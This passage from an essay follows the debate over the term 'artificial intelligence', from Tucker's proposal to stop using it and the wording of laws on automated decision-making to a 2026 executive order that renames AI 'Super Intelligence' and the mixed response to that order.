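After the apology, he and Tucker have little left to disagree about, since her rule covered only the Center's own writing. The complaint about derailing conversations applies to people who correct others, and even then it depends on the correction. If an official says that AI has detected a thousand fraudulent claims, it's useful to ask what the software does and how many of those claims turned out to be honest, but replying that the software isn't really intelligent will waste everybody's time.

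In a 2026 paper whose abstract appears in Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026), Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni argue that words such as "hallucination" and "agent" have both a narrow technical meaning and a humanlike one. They call this "strategic polysemy". "AI" seems to work in much the same way. Although defenders of the term sometimes treat its vagueness as harmless, because context usually makes the meaning clear, a seller can let customers hear the grand meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged. Writers can prevent this by giving a definition and sticking to it, whether or not they use the word.

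### Whether progress has overtaken the argument

Tucker wrote in 2022 that there was "no indication" that computers were close to being reliably mistaken for people. Three years later, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that one had been. Their interrogators held five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which they thought was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it over the real person 73 percent of the time, so they were right 27 percent of the time. Turing had predicted only that they would be right no more than 70 percent of the time. Interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, over the real person 23 percent of the time.

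Tucker could answer that a machine can pass for human without thinking, and her own reading of Turing allows for this. That answer works less well for mathematics, where AI systems have now solved problems that had been open for decades, because a correct proof doesn't depend on fooling anyone. Her claim that computers were not capable of "anything similar to" human intelligence was contestable in 2022 and looks much weaker now. Bender and Inie take the safer position that even flawless performance of a task associated with intelligence does not make a system intelligent. No amount of progress can refute that position, but for the same reason readers can't learn from it what the systems can do.

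Progress also affects the first premise. The experiments measured only people's opinion of AI, but whether people *overrate* it also depends on what it can do. The belief that AI could pass for a person in conversation was an overestimate in 2021 but correct in 2025.

None of this weakens the demand to name a system's makers, users and methods. A proof by one company's model is no evidence that a state's face matching software identifies claimants correctly. As the best systems improve, sharing a name with them can give the worst ones more undeserved credit. Unemployed people whose claims the software has blocked still need to know that the contractor is ID.me.

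Two of Tucker's rules have become harder to follow. One is to explain how a technology works. This is difficult with large language models, partly because of secrecy and partly because even their makers do not fully understand the mechanisms inside them. The other rule is never to attribute agency to the technology. It works well for a database search, but when a model finds a proof that its makers had not thought of, "the company's researchers proved the theorem" would credit them with an argument they didn't come up with. A writer can say that the researchers ran a model and that it produced the proof, which mentions the people but still attributes some of the work to the model.

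## Did official vocabulary change?

Tucker's policy covered only the Center's own writing, so it could succeed without any government noticing. But governments buy much of the software she worries about, and officials choose what to call it in contracts, regulations and public notices. If she influenced them, an official document might cite her essay, or an official might credit it. Official wording might also have moved towards her rules after March 2022, with no earlier source for the change. Wording alone would be weak evidence of her influence, since Bender, EPIC and others have made similar arguments.

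No such citation or acknowledgement seems to exist. The Digital Government Hub listed the essay where public officials could find it, but that doesn't show that any of them wrote differently afterwards. The remaining evidence is the wording of official documents.

### Laws about "automated" systems

The best candidate for a change in official vocabulary is the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a set of non-binding principles that the White House published in October 2022, seven months after Tucker's essay. Its title uses "AI", but its principles are about "automated systems", a term that covers almost any software that makes or informs decisions about people. The White House listed the Center among the many organisations it had consulted, so Tucker's colleagues had a chance to argue for her proposal.

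The wording has an earlier source, though. The Blueprint's definition includes systems derived from machine learning, statistics, or "other data processing or artificial intelligence techniques". The same phrase appears in a 2018 New York City law that set up a task force on the "automated decision systems" city agencies use. Anyone following Tucker's rules would have had to cut both "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" from the definition.

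Legislators had been writing about automated decisions for much longer. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, gives people rights against significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". It replaced a similar rule in a 1995 directive. Canada's federal government issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making in 2019.

California's term "automated decisionmaking technology" predates Tucker's proposal. It comes from a ballot measure that voters approved in November 2020, although the state's privacy agency finished its rules on the technology only in 2025. That year the agency also deleted "artificial intelligence" from its draft rules, as Tucker would have wanted. But it did so while narrowing the rules, after businesses and Governor Gavin Newsom had objected to how far they reached, so the deletion may have been a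 way to regulate less AI.

One advantage of "automated" over "AI" is that it covers simple software that does serious harm. Under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government assumed that welfare recipients had earned their annual income in equal amounts every fortnight, and demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people on that basis. Because the calculation was simple arithmetic, a law about AI might well not have covered it, but a law about automated decisions would have been more likely to.

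Still, "automated decision-making" isn't what Tucker recommends. It is another umbrella term that doesn't specify who made the software or how it works. It may even be worse than "AI" in one respect, because it suggests that the software makes the decisions. Under her fourth rule, a writer would say that an agency makes them using software.

### Why legislators keep an umbrella term

Legislators also kept writing "AI" into law. The standard definition in the U.S. Code, which dates from January 2021, describes AI as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", and adds that such systems "perceive" those environments. The EU's AI Act, which became law two years after Tucker's essay, defines an AI system partly as one that "infers" how to generate its outputs. By Tucker's standard, "decisions",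 "perceive" and "infers" are all mistakes.

There are still good reasons for a law to use a general term. Unlike Tucker's sentence about ID.me, a statute has to cover future contractors and products that nobody has invented yet. If it described a company's method too exactly, the company could escape the law by changing the method. Other laws also need a short term to refer to.

Legislators therefore pick a label and define it. The definition largely determines the law's effect, so a law that used the label "SALAMI" with the same definition would bind the same companies. Tucker's complaint that "AI" conceals what a product does has less force for laws than for newspapers, which usually don't define the term.

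The definitions have problems too. "Make predictions" describes a chatbot, but it could also describe a spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales. Sinha (2026) suggests in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that no single definition will work, because AI is what the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein called a family resemblance concept, whose members have overlapping similarities but no one feature that they all share. Sinha thinks this concept is useful for regulating technology, and points to the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who treats privacy as a cluster of separate protections. For AI, that approach would probably mean several narrower laws, each with its own terms, which is close to what EPIC has asked for.

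Some laws already regulate technology without using the term "AI". Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, restricts what companies may do with scans of people's face geometry. It is probably the closest American law comes to Tucker's preference for saying what the technology does.

Most of the official wording that fits Tucker's rules is older than her essay, and there is no good evidence that she changed any of it. The one government that has since ordered its staff to stop saying "AI" did so because its president wanted a more flattering name.

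### The Super Intelligence order

President Donald Trump complained about the name "artificial intelligence" in July 2025, at the launch of his administration's AI Action Plan. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, quotes him as saying that he didn't like "anything that's artificial" and that the technology was "pure genius". That December he tried out "supreme intelligence". On 19 September 2026 he polled his followers on Truth Social about names that included "Superior", "Extreme" and "Supreme Intelligence".

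Three days later Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that all United States documents would now use "Super Intelligence", or SI. "Let's see if I have any power," he said. "Maybe I do, and maybe I don't." A State Department official then instructed American diplomats to use the new term in their documents and remarks. After the speech Trump asked his followers to choose between "super" and "superior". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that "super" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes, and that the eventual order cites no other consultation.

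Trump signed that order, Executive Order 14434, on 29 September, and the White House published it as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits. They also "will not acknowledge" the old terms wherever the rule applies. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026).

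The order defines Super Intelligence using the U.S. Code's existing definition of artificial intelligence. Trump used the same definition in a January 2025 order, printed in the Federal Register (2025), when he was still calling the technology "AI". The new name therefore covers exactly what the old one did, so even a program that recommends how many rangers a national park will need in July could now officially count as Super Intelligence.

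This may be temporary. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to propose legislation that would define the new term. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* says the proposal must also address possible changes to how existing statutes refer to AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) puts the deadline at 28 November. By early December there was no public sign that Kratsios had met it, although he could have sent Trump a draft without publishing it. Only Congress can change the definition in the statute.

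### Compliance and resistance

Officials have mostly complied, as Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The administration has a Super Intelligence Task Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, says it is updating its communications. On 13 November, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether the failure that had grounded every flight in the United States might be related to AI. Mullin replied, "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," then said he couldn't rule anything out. Hendrix thinks Mullin was almost joking.

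The old name is still used in many places. On 8 October Trump declared that anyone who still said "artificial intelligence" was "THE ENEMY". His own White House was still using the term, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026), which cites reporting by Axios. Giella found a State Department page that announces a "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, but six of the 12 projects listed from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, including AI-extended Interfacial Separations (AXIS).

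The order sets no deadline for agencies to switch, and they don't have to alter documents they have already issued, so these lapses aren't necessarily disobedience. They still show how hard it is to remove a term built into titles, acronyms and web pages, even for a president who can give orders to the people who write them. The Center faced a much smaller version of this problem, and it had no power over anyone else's documents.

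Some technology companies followed Trump quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, as SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg used the new term on a Meta earnings call, and Jensen Huang, then the chief executive of Nvidia, defended it in an interview. These companies want the administration's goodwill and lose nothing by using a name that makes their products sound more powerful, so their support doesn't show that the name is more accurate.

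Newsom refused and ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", whatever "rebranded or different terminology" the federal government used. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in December that from next year Congress would not call AI "SI" either. He made an exception for frontier large language models that have reached superintelligence or come close to it, which makes his rule more precise than Trump's.

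But neither man was defending Tucker's position. Newsom's order requires California's agencies to use the term that she wants writers to drop. After the president called people who said "artificial intelligence" the enemy, using the term became a way to oppose him. Critics who had spent years attacking the term then found that the more sensible side of the argument was using it.

People who have to follow the rules must now deal with two vocabularies. Dickey, a privacy lawyer, points out that organisations may see "SI" in federal material while statutes, state laws, contracts and their own policies still use "AI". The two terms may refer to the same systems in some settings but not others. A supplier answering a federal questionnaire about its SI, for example, will have to check whether the agency means everything in the old definition or only the most advanced models.

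### The argument over the new name

The administration's stated reason is that the technology has outgrown its name. The order, as Giella quotes it, describes today's frontier systems as doing "much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence". A White House fact sheet similarly complains that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The complaint is reasonable for a model that proves theorems its makers could not prove. People who hear "artificial" as "fake" might well underrate such a model.

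But the new name covers everything in the old definition, including software that schedules park rangers, while the reason for it applies only to frontier systems. Bender argues that impressive products lend credibility to unimpressive ones with the same label. If so, a more flattering label probably makes the problem worse, although nobody seems to have tested its effect on the public.

The order also describes today's technologies as far exceeding what people envisioned when the term "artificial intelligence" first came into use, which is doubtful. The best current systems match the ambitions in McCarthy's 1955 proposal well, but they don't far exceed them.

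Another problem is that "superintelligence" already had a meaning. Researchers and companies generally use it for an intellect beyond human ability, and some people want to outlaw such an intellect. The day after Trump's speech at the United Nations, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, by which they meant one type of AI (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Under the administration's definition, a ban on Super Intelligence would cover all AI. Trump seems to switch between the two meanings. In December he said that the technology "might be too super" at times and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that", a concern that doesn't fit most of what the definition covers.

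Critics have objected to the new name for several reasons. Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, thinks Trump removed the wrong word from "artificial intelligence". He argues that the shared language around AI already puts "far too much emphasis on intelligence, and far too little on artifice". "Artificial" can mean fake, which is how Trump hears it, but it can also mean made by people. If readers take it the second way, it is the more useful word, because it reminds them that somebody is responsible.

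Sinha, writing the day before Trump signed the order, objects to both names. He claims that such terms "actively distort our cognitive understanding" of computer systems and derail law and policy. Most of the experiments on wording found small effects or none, so they don't support a claim this strong. Hendrix connects the change to what he calls Trump's obsession with maintaining "a dominant posture", and notes that the stated goal of US policy is global technological dominance. That may well explain why Trump wanted a new name, but a bad motive wouldn't make the name inaccurate. Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, reports that some experts object more directly, calling the term more aspirational than accurate.

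There is little sign that this debate drew on the earlier one. Litt's contrast between intelligence and artifice recalls the title of Tucker's essay, *Artifice and Intelligence*, but the wordplay is obvious enough that two writers could have found it separately. Sinha's history of the term and its metaphors draws on Minsky, Wittgenstein and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rather than on Tucker, Quintarelli or Bender. Hendrix's timeline of the renaming starts with Trump's remarks in July 2025. Sinha and Hendrix were both writing in Tech Policy Press, the magazine that had republished Tucker's essay four years earlier.

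Trump and Tucker each decided that "artificial intelligence" gave people the wrong idea and told the institution they headed to stop using it. Both also treated the change partly as an experiment, in Trump's case to find out whether he had the power to change a word. But joining Tucker's experiment was voluntary, while Trump called people who kept using the old term the enemy.

The larger difference is that an official can follow Trump's order without learning anything about the system, whereas Tucker's rules require finding out about it. In her example about unemployment benefits, Tucker objected to a sentence saying that states use AI to verify people's identities. A federal agency following the order would change "AI" to "Super Intelligence", but the sentence still wouldn't mention ID.me.
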